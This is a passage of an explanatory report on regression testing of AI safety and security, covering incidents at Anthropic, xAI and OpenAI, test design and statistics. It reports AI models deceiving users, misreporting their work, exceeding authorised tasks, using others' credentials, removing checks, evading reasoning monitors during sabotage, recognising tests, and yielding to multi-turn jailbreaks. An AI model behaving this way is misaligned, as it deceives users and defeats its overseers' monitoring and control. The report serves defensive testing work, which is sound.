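The last fault affected how the software picks each next word. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote this code and removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. However, the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips. This fault appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests processed together), and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the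 next time. Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for its Haiku 3.5 model and on 12 September for Opus 3.

Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because the models often recover from an isolated mistake and still reach a good answer. The results were also noisy. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late in the month. Privacy rules limited which conversations its engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change in traffic.

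The public learned of the causes in stages. In *Model output quality* (2025), a notice published on 9 September, Anthropic thanked users for the detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs. The notice described two faults but omitted the corrupted characters, which Anthropic had dealt with a week earlier.

Catching these three faults would have required different tests. A test before release could not have revealed the misrouting, because the error arose in live traffic and grew through a change that seemed unrelated to the model. Only repeated tests on the live service could have caught it, but until 29 August a suite of 100 prompts would have had fewer than one request misrouted on average, and the answer to that request might still have been fine. The corrupted characters were far easier to detect. Software can easily count Thai letters in English answers, and Anthropic has since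 added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. To find the compiler fault, engineers would have needed to compare the code that picks words with a slower, exact method under production conditions.

Anthropic later said it had built evaluations that more reliably distinguish a working system from a broken one, and that it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This may have helped in 2026, when the company could immediately confirm that its serving software had not caused the Claude Code complaints. But the new faults were in Claude Code's settings, prompt and handling of past reasoning, and Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users described.

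### The change bypassed review, or came from outside the prompt

Users of the social network X can address Grok in a post and get a public reply. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody edited Grok's system prompt to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Platformer reported that Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary.

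xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification", according to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, and did not identify who had made it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. Users noticed the strange replies, which stopped within a few hours, and xAI offered its explanation more than a day later. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025).

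A test built into an approval process can't catch a change that skips the process. A small test of the live system could have caught this one, because Grok raised the subject in response to ordinary questions. The test would have needed to run about every hour, since the behaviour might have stopped before a nightly test ran.

xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts, promising further checks on employees who edit them, and setting up a monitoring team to work around the clock. Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". At about 11 pm on 7 July, xAI had updated code that helped to assemble Grok's instructions, and the update brought back some old instructions that the company had retired. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI held responsible after a series of ablations.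 They encouraged Grok to offend "politically correct" people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply as a human would. As a result, Grok echoed extremist views in the threads it joined. xAI noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled Grok on X, 16 hours after the update.

This is the closest to a security regression of the nine changes that reached users. Anyone could write a hateful post and get Grok to agree with it, and Musk said that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. In its statement, xAI mentioned no tests before the update. Replaying a few hostile threads against the whole system after every change would probably have exposed the problem. But a suite that ran only when someone edited the main prompt would have missed it, because this change came from other code. xAI did replay the posts and threads that had triggered the replies,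 but only afterwards, to confirm that its fix had worked.

The problem may have lasted longer than 16 hours. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), published by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that xAI had edited Grok's public prompt over the preceding weekend to say that it should not avoid politically incorrect claims. If that edit contributed, the regression began several days earlier.

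xAI also said that it had added new checks before release, but outsiders have little means of judging them. The company released its next model, Grok 4, that same month without a safety report, according to Fortune (2025). It then discovered after launch that the new model had similar problems.

### The company measured the loss and accepted it

The longest of the Claude Code regressions began as a deliberate trade-off. Users had complained that Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium reasoning effort gave slightly worse results much faster on most tasks. On 4 March 2026 the company made medium the default and explained why inside the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default. On 7 April, after 34 days, the company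 restored the higher default.

In this case the tests had detected the loss. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, or perhaps its test tasks were easier than the users' work. Running the same tests more often would have shown the same small loss. It is debatable whether this was a regression, because Anthropic had not published a minimum level of quality for the product.

OpenAI accepted a regression that bears more directly on safety when it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts, and separate software monitors this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes complete acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI released the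 model anyway, noting that these results came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often overall.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But the UK government's AI Security Institute, using its own simulated environment, found that Astra took unsanctioned attack actions more often than Sol, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI cancels its latest chatbot* (2026). Both results may be correct, since the tasks were different.

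### Regressions that companies caught before release

Later that September, OpenAI withheld a model because of regressions like these. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the model sometimes turned to outside tools when this was unsafe, and that OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

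The model had also become less inclined to give up when a task became hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. This improvement may well be connected to the regression, because a model that pushes through obstacles may also push past a limit set by the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the two were difficult to balance. The GPT-4o update had also improved by some measures while getting worse by another. The difference in 2026 was that OpenAI had measured what got worse and stopped the launch because of the result. The press accounts give no scores, so the size of the regression is unclear.

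The most direct example of a security regression came in November 2026, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI reported in its system card, which describes its safety tests, that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. It then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes this passage and judges that the adjustment only partly made up for the loss.

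Either a scoped test or a broader search could have found these regressions. Two months earlier, OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, in effect a regression suite, and by running new automated red teaming. If it did the same for GPT-6.2, the old jailbreaks may have started working again, or the automated red teaming may have found different ones. The summary that thezvi quotes doesn't include enough detail to tell which happened.

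The same system card reports that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of a similar fault. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have applied a different standard.

All the regressions caught before release were in entirely new models, which companies test heavily. Most of the changes that got through, such as a line in a prompt, a default setting or an adjustment to traffic, looked minor to the people making them. OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o episode that no launch should count as small, and the later Claude Code incidents support that view.

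### How long each regression lasted

The table gives the number of days from release until the company reversed or repaired the change. The last three columns are judgements based on the companies' accounts. The Claude Code length limit is the only case where a later test result supports the judgement. The judgements about the annual assessment assume that experts happened to be at work while the regression was live.

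| Regression | Time live | Annual assessment, if under way at the time | Frequent narrow tests | Broad test at the moment of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy, April 2025 | 5 days | Probably | Yes, if one covered sycophancy | Raised doubts, which OpenAI overruled |
| Grok's political prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | Yes | Yes, if run about hourly on the live system | No, because the edit skipped review |
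| Grok's retired instructions, July 2025 | 16 hours | Yes | Yes, with hostile threads | Probably, if changes to other code triggered it |
| Claude misrouting, August 2025 | 30 days to the fix, 42 to its full rollout on Anthropic's platform | Unlikely | Only on the live service, and with many requests | No |
| Claude's corrupted characters, August 2025 | 8 days | Perhaps, as an oddity | Yes, with a simple character check | Perhaps |
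| Claude's compiler fault, August 2025 | About 10 days (Haiku 3.5), 18 (Opus 3) | Unlikely | Only under production conditions | Only under production conditions |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | 34 days | Unlikely without an earlier result to compare | Would have shown the same small loss | Showed a loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | Unlikely | Yes, if one resumed an idle session | Unlikely |
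| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | 4 days | Unlikely | No, since weeks of testing missed it | Probably |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception and overreach, September 2026 | Never released | Not needed | Not reported | Yes |
| GPT-6.2's weaker jailbreak resistance, November 2026 | Adjusted before release, perhaps only in part | Not needed | Perhaps, using old jailbreaks | Yes |

A regression stays live for longer than its exposure time, which ends when someone detects it. OpenAI knew about the sycophancy after three days and took two more to remove it. It is hard to say when Anthropic's serving faults were detected, because users were complaining weeks before the company was convinced that anything was wrong.

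Users played a large part in finding most of these regressions, but security testers can't count on the same help. Users have every reason to complain about a coding assistant that becomes forgetful, but someone who discovers that a bank's assistant now reveals other people's balances may keep quiet and exploit it. The customers whose balances leak may never find out. A security regression could therefore stay live much longer than these did.

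### Which regressions never appear in a postmortem

Companies usually publish a postmortem after a failure has become too public to ignore. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it does not typically share so much technical detail, but did so because of the scale and complexity of the problems. The published cases are therefore a skewed sample that leaves out regressions companies fixed quietly and nearly all of those their tests caught before release.

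Nobody can calculate from these incidents what share of regressions any kind of test catches. If a company's tests stopped 95 of every 100 harmful changes and it published an account of three of the five that got through, readers would see only the three failures and might conclude that the tests hardly work. The reports on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 correct this impression only slightly.

The recorded durations of regressions are also skewed, because a regression that nobody has noticed has no end date or postmortem. The longest-lived regressions are therefore the most likely to be missing from the record. This may make annual assessments look worse than they are, because a fault that stays hidden for a year lasts long enough for an annual assessment to find it.

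All the published accounts come from companies that train their own models. Deployers such as the bank usually have fewer people to test their own changes.

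## What does each kind of test find, and what does it miss?

Coverage is the share of possible kinds of regression that a test could reveal. Running a test more often doesn't increase its coverage. If the bank's suite contains no requests for other people's balances, it can't reveal that the assistant has begun to disclose them, however often it runs. Experts can find failures that nobody had listed, and a regression suite can then check for them after every change.

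### What experts find

Experts can follow up anything that looks odd without knowing in advance what they are looking for. Some AI companies now give part of this work to programs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents, which are AI models given a large computing budget to try to make another model misbehave. The agents change the task or its surroundings, observe the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI does not report how often these failures happened or how many its existing tests would have missed.

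Some failures occur only when parts of a system work together. In Anthropic's pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, the model put instructions for a chemical weapon into a spreadsheet and kept accounts for a criminal gang. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, such misuse was absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Anthropic concluded that its usual training probably works less well in graphical interfaces.

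The previous model, Opus 4.5, gave similar results in the same environment, so this was not a regression. The weakness had gone unnoticed for at least one generation. A text-only suite would have shown little wrong with either model, and an assessment of Opus 4.6 alone could easily have led people to blame the upgrade.

Experts also decide what a good response is. A model that refuses every question about suicide has a perfect refusal rate, but a psychologist would fail it for offering no support to someone in danger. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, reports that Anthropic recommends involving psychologists, biologists or political scientists, depending on the risk.

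Small changes in a failure rate are much harder for experts to find. Suppose the bank's assistant wrongly answers 1% of balance requests before an update and 4% after it. An expert who tries a dozen such requests will probably see no failures with either version. Experts also have limited time, which they tend to spend looking for new weaknesses rather than repeating hundreds of requests that the assistant refused last year.

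### How much more an adaptive attacker finds

Attackers can change their approach after a refusal, but many stored tests send a single fixed prompt. Cisco, which sells network and security products, compared single prompts with multi-turn conversations on 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, the company sent 30,090 single prompts and held 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 adversarial messages. The table shows the attack success rates for five of the models. The last column is calculated from Cisco's figures, as explained below.

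| Model | Single prompts | Conversations | Expected from five independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | 99% |

The conversations look far more dangerous than single prompts for most models, but part of the difference comes from the number of tries, as it did with Llama 2. Each conversation contained nearly five adversarial messages on average. If each message succeeded independently with the single-prompt probability p, the chance of at least one success in five would be 1 − (1 − p)⁵. This accounts for the whole difference for Claude and Grok, most of it for Gemini, and a little under half for GPT-5.4.

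Repetition alone probably achieves less than the formula predicts, because a model that refuses a request will often refuse a rewording too. Adaptation may therefore explain more of the gap than the table indicates. But the formula fails for Nova Micro, which resisted attacks in conversations better than single-prompt attacks. Either the two sets of attacks differed in difficulty, or longer conversations help Amazon's models resist. Small differences between models also mean little, because there were fewer than 100 conversations per model on average.

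Even so, results on single prompts are a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks in conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate in conversations of any model tested, about 8%, despite a relatively high rate on single prompts. An update could therefore improve one rate and worsen the other, although Cisco did not compare successive versions.

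Settings also made a large difference. When Cisco turned on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode, the success rate of attacks in conversations fell from 88.3% to 43.5%. A deployer who turned reasoning off to save money could roughly double that rate without changing the model. A suite of stored conversations would probably detect this, but only if the team ran it with the same settings as the product.

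Academic researchers have found a similar gap for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. Petersen's *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules* describes STING, an automated attacker from the Swiss university EPFL. STING splits a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless and adapts them as the conversation proceeds. Across 176 harmful tasks, some models completed about twice as many with STING as in existing single-prompt tests. The researchers were surprised to find similar completion rates in all seven languages they tried. For agents, translating a test suite may therefore add less coverage than turning its prompts into conversations.

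STING and OpenAI's auditors are programs, so a team could run something similar after every update. Adaptive attacks are therefore no longer limited to occasional expert assessments. Anthropic recommends a related method, in which one AI model plays the user and responds to the tested model's answers. Business Standard reports that a conversation fails if any response is inappropriate, even after several good ones.

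Simulated conversations go differently each time, even when the tested system hasn't changed, so testers need to run more of them to detect a change. A fixed script sends the same messages every time, but later messages can stop making sense once a new version gives an unexpected reply.

### From a finding to a rule that blocks a release

Suppose a red team finds that the bank's assistant refuses to state another customer's balance, but includes it in a draft letter after several ordinary questions about joint accounts. The testers first repeat the conversation to confirm that the failure recurs, and remove any messages that aren't needed to cause it. They then write down the requirement that the assistant must not disclose a balance in any form to anyone except the account holder.

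One conversation is a narrow check, so the testers add variants. A common method is metamorphic testing, which makes changes to an input whose effect on the correct answer is known. A typing error should not change whether a film review counts as positive, but inserting "not" may reverse it. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a regression-testing tool for text classifiers based on this principle. In the bank's case, the system should still refuse if the testers change the stranger's name or add extra spaces. The testers can generate hundreds of variants without deciding the right response to each one separately.

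Next, the testers need a grader, the program or person that decides whether a response passes. If the test account has an unusual invented balance, such as £4,317.62, a program can search the letter for that number. It would miss "a little over four thousand pounds", so the testers also need a person or an AI judge to read the responses. If they use an AI judge, they need to check its ratings too. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warns that an AI judge may rate a response containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning.

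The grader also has to catch excessive refusals. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* asks researchers to state exactly what counts as a pass and to treat unnecessary refusals as failures. The bank can add a case in which the real account holder, logged in, asks for the same letter and must receive it. Without that case, an update that made the assistant refuse every letter request would pass.

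The assistant still fails the new case at this stage, so the case can't detect a regression until the bank fixes the weakness. Once the repaired system passes, the testers run the case several times and save the results as a baseline. They should keep the full responses as well as the verdicts, so they can regrade the old responses if they change the judge. They also need to record the model name, system prompt, tools, settings and date.

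Finally, deployers have to decide which results stop a release. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that they sort their test cases by risk and set a separate threshold for each category. In the paper's example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, format every structured output correctly and commit no security violations. If it misses any threshold, the team reviews the update before adopting it. With separate thresholds, better formatting can't offset weaker security, as it could in an average.

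SC Media reports that Cisco has proposed that providers hold a new model for a safety review if it does more than three percentage points worse against any of the most successful attack techniques or on any of the most vulnerable kinds of content. That limit may suit a provider that tests thousands of prompts, but it is too loose for the bank's balance requests.

A rule based on change can also let small losses accumulate. Hossain and colleagues compare each new version with the last one the team accepted, and then make the new version the baseline. If the limit is five points, five updates in a row could each lose four points, for a total of 20, without raising an alarm. The team can avoid this by also keeping the original baseline and comparing every new version with both.

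### Evidence from two small trials

Hossain and colleagues tested their tool on four versions of a classifier, each made by retraining or shrinking the previous one. In 81 comparisons between successive versions, they flagged 16 regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release under their rules. In the clearest case, retraining raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 46% to 73% but made the model more sensitive to extra spaces. Among the examples that both versions got right, the share whose answers stayed the same when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

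This shows that a stored suite can reveal damage that an average hides, but the trial was very different from the bank's situation. The models belonged to the BERT family, an older type of language model, and they only assigned labels. The tests involved no attacker and no requests that the models should refuse. The researchers also had no independent list of regressions to compare with their 16, so we can't tell how many the tool missed. Five of the nine test groups raised no alarm even though their pass rates fell by two to five points.

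Chishti and colleagues tried their method on current language models on a very small scale. They wrote 25 prompts for code that checks logins, validates data or produces structured output, and ran each prompt three to five times on Claude models through the ordinary web interface. The login and database code was largely stable across seven models, but structured output often changed. For example, one model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and others returned empty results.

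The result closest to security concerned a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4, which passed every test one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign that Anthropic silently changed its infrastructure, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, because other prompts in their tests passed in one run and failed in the next with no change. The web interface also gave them no exact version number and no control over the settings. They acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and don't know how much of a system's behaviour their prompts cover.

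### Can a small subset stand in for the full suite?

In ordinary software, testers can often skip most of a test suite safely. A program can trace which functions use which others, so if an engineer edits the function that converts currencies, the program can run only the tests that depend on it. This works as long as the record of dependencies is complete.

A language model has no such record. Fine-tuning can alter any of its responses, and a line added to the system prompt becomes part of every request. Testers can trace the dependencies of some parts around the model. If someone edits the bank's page about mortgages, testers can find the stored questions that retrieve the page and rerun them. For a new model or system prompt, they have to guess which cases are at risk.

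In a 2023 study of toxic comments, Ma and colleagues showed how unreliable such guesses can be. On average, an update changed 10.9% of individual labels from right to wrong, far too many to investigate one by one. Accuracy fell for 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update.

The effect of an update also depended on the prompt. When OpenAI replaced the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 with the June version, accuracy on online comments fell by 9.6 points with the simplest prompt but, based on the published accuracies, rose by 4.1 points with a prompt that included two labelled examples. A deployer has to test updates with its own prompt because a provider's result with a different prompt may show the opposite change.

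Even the direction of change depended on the choice of test cases. One update improved accuracy by 11.8 points on general online comments but reduced it by 16.8 points on discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ma and colleagues suspect a new training method was the cause. Perhaps the newer model called fewer texts toxic. Only 4% of the general comments were toxic, compared with 43% of the GitHub discussions, so a more lenient model would become more accurate on the comments and less accurate on the discussions. Consistent with this, 90% of the regressions on GitHub discussions, across every update, were on toxic ones. Safety test suites have a similar problem, because the balance of harmful and harmless prompts can determine whether the average score rises or falls.

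Testing only a subset of borderline cases, where the model already seemed unsure, would have missed most of the regressions. Of those regressions, 63.8% occurred on items where the model seemed completely certain, giving the same label in all 20 repeated runs.

In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tried to predict which correct answers a model update would break. They studied updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, maths and programming. They started with the new model's confidence, meaning the probability it assigned to its own answer, and measured whether adding other signals, such as how far the old and new models' probabilities differed, improved the prediction. Their score was the chance that a broken answer receives a higher risk estimate than an answer that stayed correct, where 50% is no better than guessing.

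Confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, while differences between the versions' probabilities helped most often on harder maths and programming. Combining several signals rarely improved on the best single one. The programming results are based on only 10 to 40 broken answers per update and test set, and none of the tasks involved harmful requests or refusals.

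These signals could reduce the number of answers people have to grade, but not the number of cases to run. A tester has to run the new model on a case to measure its confidence, and run both models to compare their probabilities. The signals also require access to the model's internal values, which providers of closed models don't offer. Sheng and Lu suggest using them to send risky requests back to the old model, which works only while the old model is still available.

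Teams still need quick checks for small edits. Alteron has a fast mode, which samples a few examples of each kind, and a full mode for releases. Hossain and colleagues don't report how many of the 16 regressions the fast mode would have caught, and a team would need that number before relying on the fast mode.

A purely random subset can miss every case in a small category. Suppose the bank has 2,000 stored cases, of which ten concern other customers' balances, and runs 100 at random after each edit. Each of the ten has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that all ten are left out is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. A safer subset includes every case for the few requirements that must never fail and a rotating sample from every other category. The full set can then run before a release and after any change of model.

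### How a fixed suite goes stale

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations that someone built. Such a score becomes less informative as people adjust the system to the tests. The bank's engineers might rewrite the system prompt until the system passes all 200 of their adversarial prompts. They may have fixed the underlying weakness or only the responses to those 200 wordings, and the suite can't show which.

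If test questions end up in a model's training data, even unintentionally, the model may do well by recognising them. Anthropic therefore recommends new and varied test data. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that small formatting choices, such as whether questions are multiple-choice and the order of the options, can also change scores. A model tuned to one format may do worse when a real user asks the same question in a different form.

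Attackers also develop new methods after testers write a suite. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* ranked models by the number of harmful responses they gave to 1,000 human-written prompts. The prompts were deliberately varied, with slang, fiction and appeals to authority, but Scale AI has marked the ranking as deprecated since January 2025. Rerunning the prompts can still show whether a model has become weaker against those attacks, but not how well it resists attacks invented since.

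Models may also recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026, on LessWrong) collects figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The transcripts came from an automated audit, so the problem affects broad audits as well as stored suites.

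Models do not always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests kept some value for comparing models. But a change in score between two versions of a model could partly reflect a change in how readily they recognise a test. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about the size or direction of this effect.

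An old test suite can still detect the return of old faults. If every recent version passes every case, the suite can't rank them, but any new failure stands out. Old faults do return, as xAI found when an update restored instructions it had retired from Grok. Deleting cases because they have become easy would therefore be a mistake. The greater danger is that people treat a perfect score on old attacks as evidence that the system resists new ones.

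### Keeping a stored set and a fresh one

The usual remedy is to keep the stored set and add a fresh set of cases for each major test. The stored set allows comparison over time, and the fresh set shows whether the results hold for cases that nobody has tuned the system to pass. Running the fresh set on both the old and new versions helps distinguish a regression from a harder set of cases.

| Stored set after the update | Fresh set, compared on both versions | Most likely explanation |
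|---|---|---|
| Worse | Worse | A broad regression |
| Worse | No worse | An old fault has returned, or the damage is limited to a few cases |
| No worse | Worse | A regression outside the stored cases, perhaps because someone tuned the system to them |
| No worse | No worse | No regression large enough to detect, of the kinds that either set covers |

If a single version of the bank's assistant passes 99% of its stored cases but only 90% of fresh ones written to the same instructions, its engineers have probably tuned it to the stored wordings. They can reduce this risk by making sure that whoever edits the prompt doesn't see the fresh cases until the release decision.

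OpenAI already connects the two kinds of test. When its auditor agents find a failure that no existing test covers, the company confirms the finding and builds a fixed test from it. OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has different models continue them from the same point. A deployer with enough users, and permission to use their conversations, could renew its test cases this way, though ordinary conversations contain few attacks.

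Outside testers can also supply new test cases. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, so each company's models were tested on questions its own staff had not written. A smaller deployer could exchange test cases with a similar company, or ask each year's red team for scripts that the deployer can rerun.

Fresh cases can still share the blind spots of the people or programs that write them. A generator that produces only text prompts would not have revealed how Claude behaved in a spreadsheet, however many prompts it wrote. Somebody has to periodically review how people now use the product, and any tools the company has added, to find kinds of failure that neither set includes.

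## How many test runs does it take to tell a regression from chance?

Even a test suite with the right cases can lead to the wrong conclusion, because a language model often answers the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Suppose the bank's assistant fails 10 of 200 adversarial prompts before an update and 16 after it. The update may have weakened the assistant, or the difference may be due to chance. If the assistant's true failure rate were 6.5% throughout, about a quarter of such comparisons would show a gap of six failures or more.

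### Why identical prompts give different answers

The serving software usually picks each word at random, weighted by the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer every time.

A language model set to always pick the most probable word can still answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, as *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) explains. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. That order varies with the hardware, the software and even the other requests in the same batch. A tiny difference can change which word is most probable, and the rest of the answer then continues from a different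 word.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters to measure how consistently they refused. Each model received each request 20 times across four temperatures, and an AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the label changed at least once in the 20 runs. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests received different labels within five runs. The judge caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for one model.

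Larsen recommends one run per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones, which is usually enough to find a prompt's most common label. That label may suit a general safety benchmark, but not a strict security requirement. If the bank's assistant refuses a balance request 19 times and discloses the balance once, it has failed, so the bank should count every failure rather than take a majority vote.

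### How many prompts one comparison needs

The false alarm rate is the probability that a test reports a change when nothing has changed. Power is the probability that it reports a regression of a given size when the regression is present. Testers choose both, decide how large a rise in failures they want to detect, and then calculate how many prompts to run. If p₁ is the old failure rate and p₂ the new one, each version needs about

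n = (z for the false alarm rate + z for power)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

prompts. The z values come from the normal distribution. A false alarm rate of 5%, counting alarms in both directions, gives 1.96, and a power of 80% gives 0.84. Their sum squared is 7.85.

To detect a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, the bank therefore needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.05², or about 430 prompts per version. A rise from 2% to 4% also doubles the failure rate but needs about 1,140, because the difference is smaller and the formula divides by its square. With 200 prompts per version, the bank could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the new rate reached about 13%.

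A bank that wants alarms only when the system gets worse can use 1.64 instead of 1.96, which reduces the number of prompts needed from 430 to about 340. Keeping 1.96 and raising the power to 90% increases it to about 580. At 80% power, the test misses one in five regressions of the chosen size and a larger share of smaller ones, so the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the system is unchanged.

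### What the bank gains by reusing the same prompts

The formula assumes that each version is tested on its own random sample of prompts. A regression suite sends both versions the same prompts, which usually makes the comparison more precise because prompts that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other.

Kübler and colleagues base their method on McNemar's test, published in 1947. Testers count only the prompts that one version passes and the other fails. If the update made no overall difference, each of these disagreements is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose the bank runs 220 prompts on both versions, and 13 change from pass to fail while 2 change from fail to pass. Fifteen coin tosses give 13 or more heads only 0.4% of the time, so the bank has good evidence of a regression.

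The number of prompts needed now depends on how often results flip in either direction. If f is the share of prompts whose results flip and d is the rise in the failure rate, the bank needs about 7.85 × f / d² prompts. For a rise from 5% to 10% in which 6% of prompts get worse and 1% get better, that is 7.85 × 0.07 / 0.05², or about 220, roughly half the earlier figure. But if the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, about 14% of results flip and the number needed returns to about the earlier figure.

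The advantage grows when the versions are very similar. Kübler and colleagues at Amazon study ways to make models cheaper to run, which often change few answers. For a typical model with 50% accuracy and 10% of results flipping, they calculate that treating the samples as independent overstates the uncertainty by a factor of 2.2, so a tester would need about five times as many prompts. In one trial, their test detected an accuracy loss of only 0.79% after engineers compressed part of a Llama model's calculations. If there were no real loss, a result that lopsided would occur about once in 59,000 tests. These results measure quality rather than security, and a new model generation will probably flip far more answers than compression does.

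Kübler and colleagues also recommend removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, since they use up test runs but add almost no information about the average. This is poor advice for a security suite, because most regressions in the study of toxic comments were on items where the old model's answer had seemed certain.

Like an average, McNemar's test can still hide damage to a single requirement. It would show a clear improvement for the update described earlier that fixed 25 adversarial prompts and broke 10. If the bank sets a separate threshold for balance requests, that category needs enough prompts to be tested on its own.

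### When failures are rare

A bank will want its assistant to disclose balances far less than 2% of the time. When failures are this rare, testers often see none and need to know what that result proves.

If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so zero failures in n runs puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95% confidence. After 300 clean runs the bound is about 1%, so the true rate could still be 0.9%, and an attacker with a few hundred tries would almost certainly succeed against a system with that rate. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs, and even then the bound covers only the kinds of request that the testers sampled.

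A single failure after the update is also hard to interpret. If the old version passed 300 runs and the new one fails once in 300, the bank has found a breach of its requirement and should fix it, but it hasn't shown that the update caused the breach. A version with a failure rate of 0.5% passes all 300 runs 22% of the time, so the old version may have had the same weakness. If the old version is still available, running the failed prompt several hundred times on both versions would help determine whether the update was the cause.

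### Grader errors and groups of similar prompts

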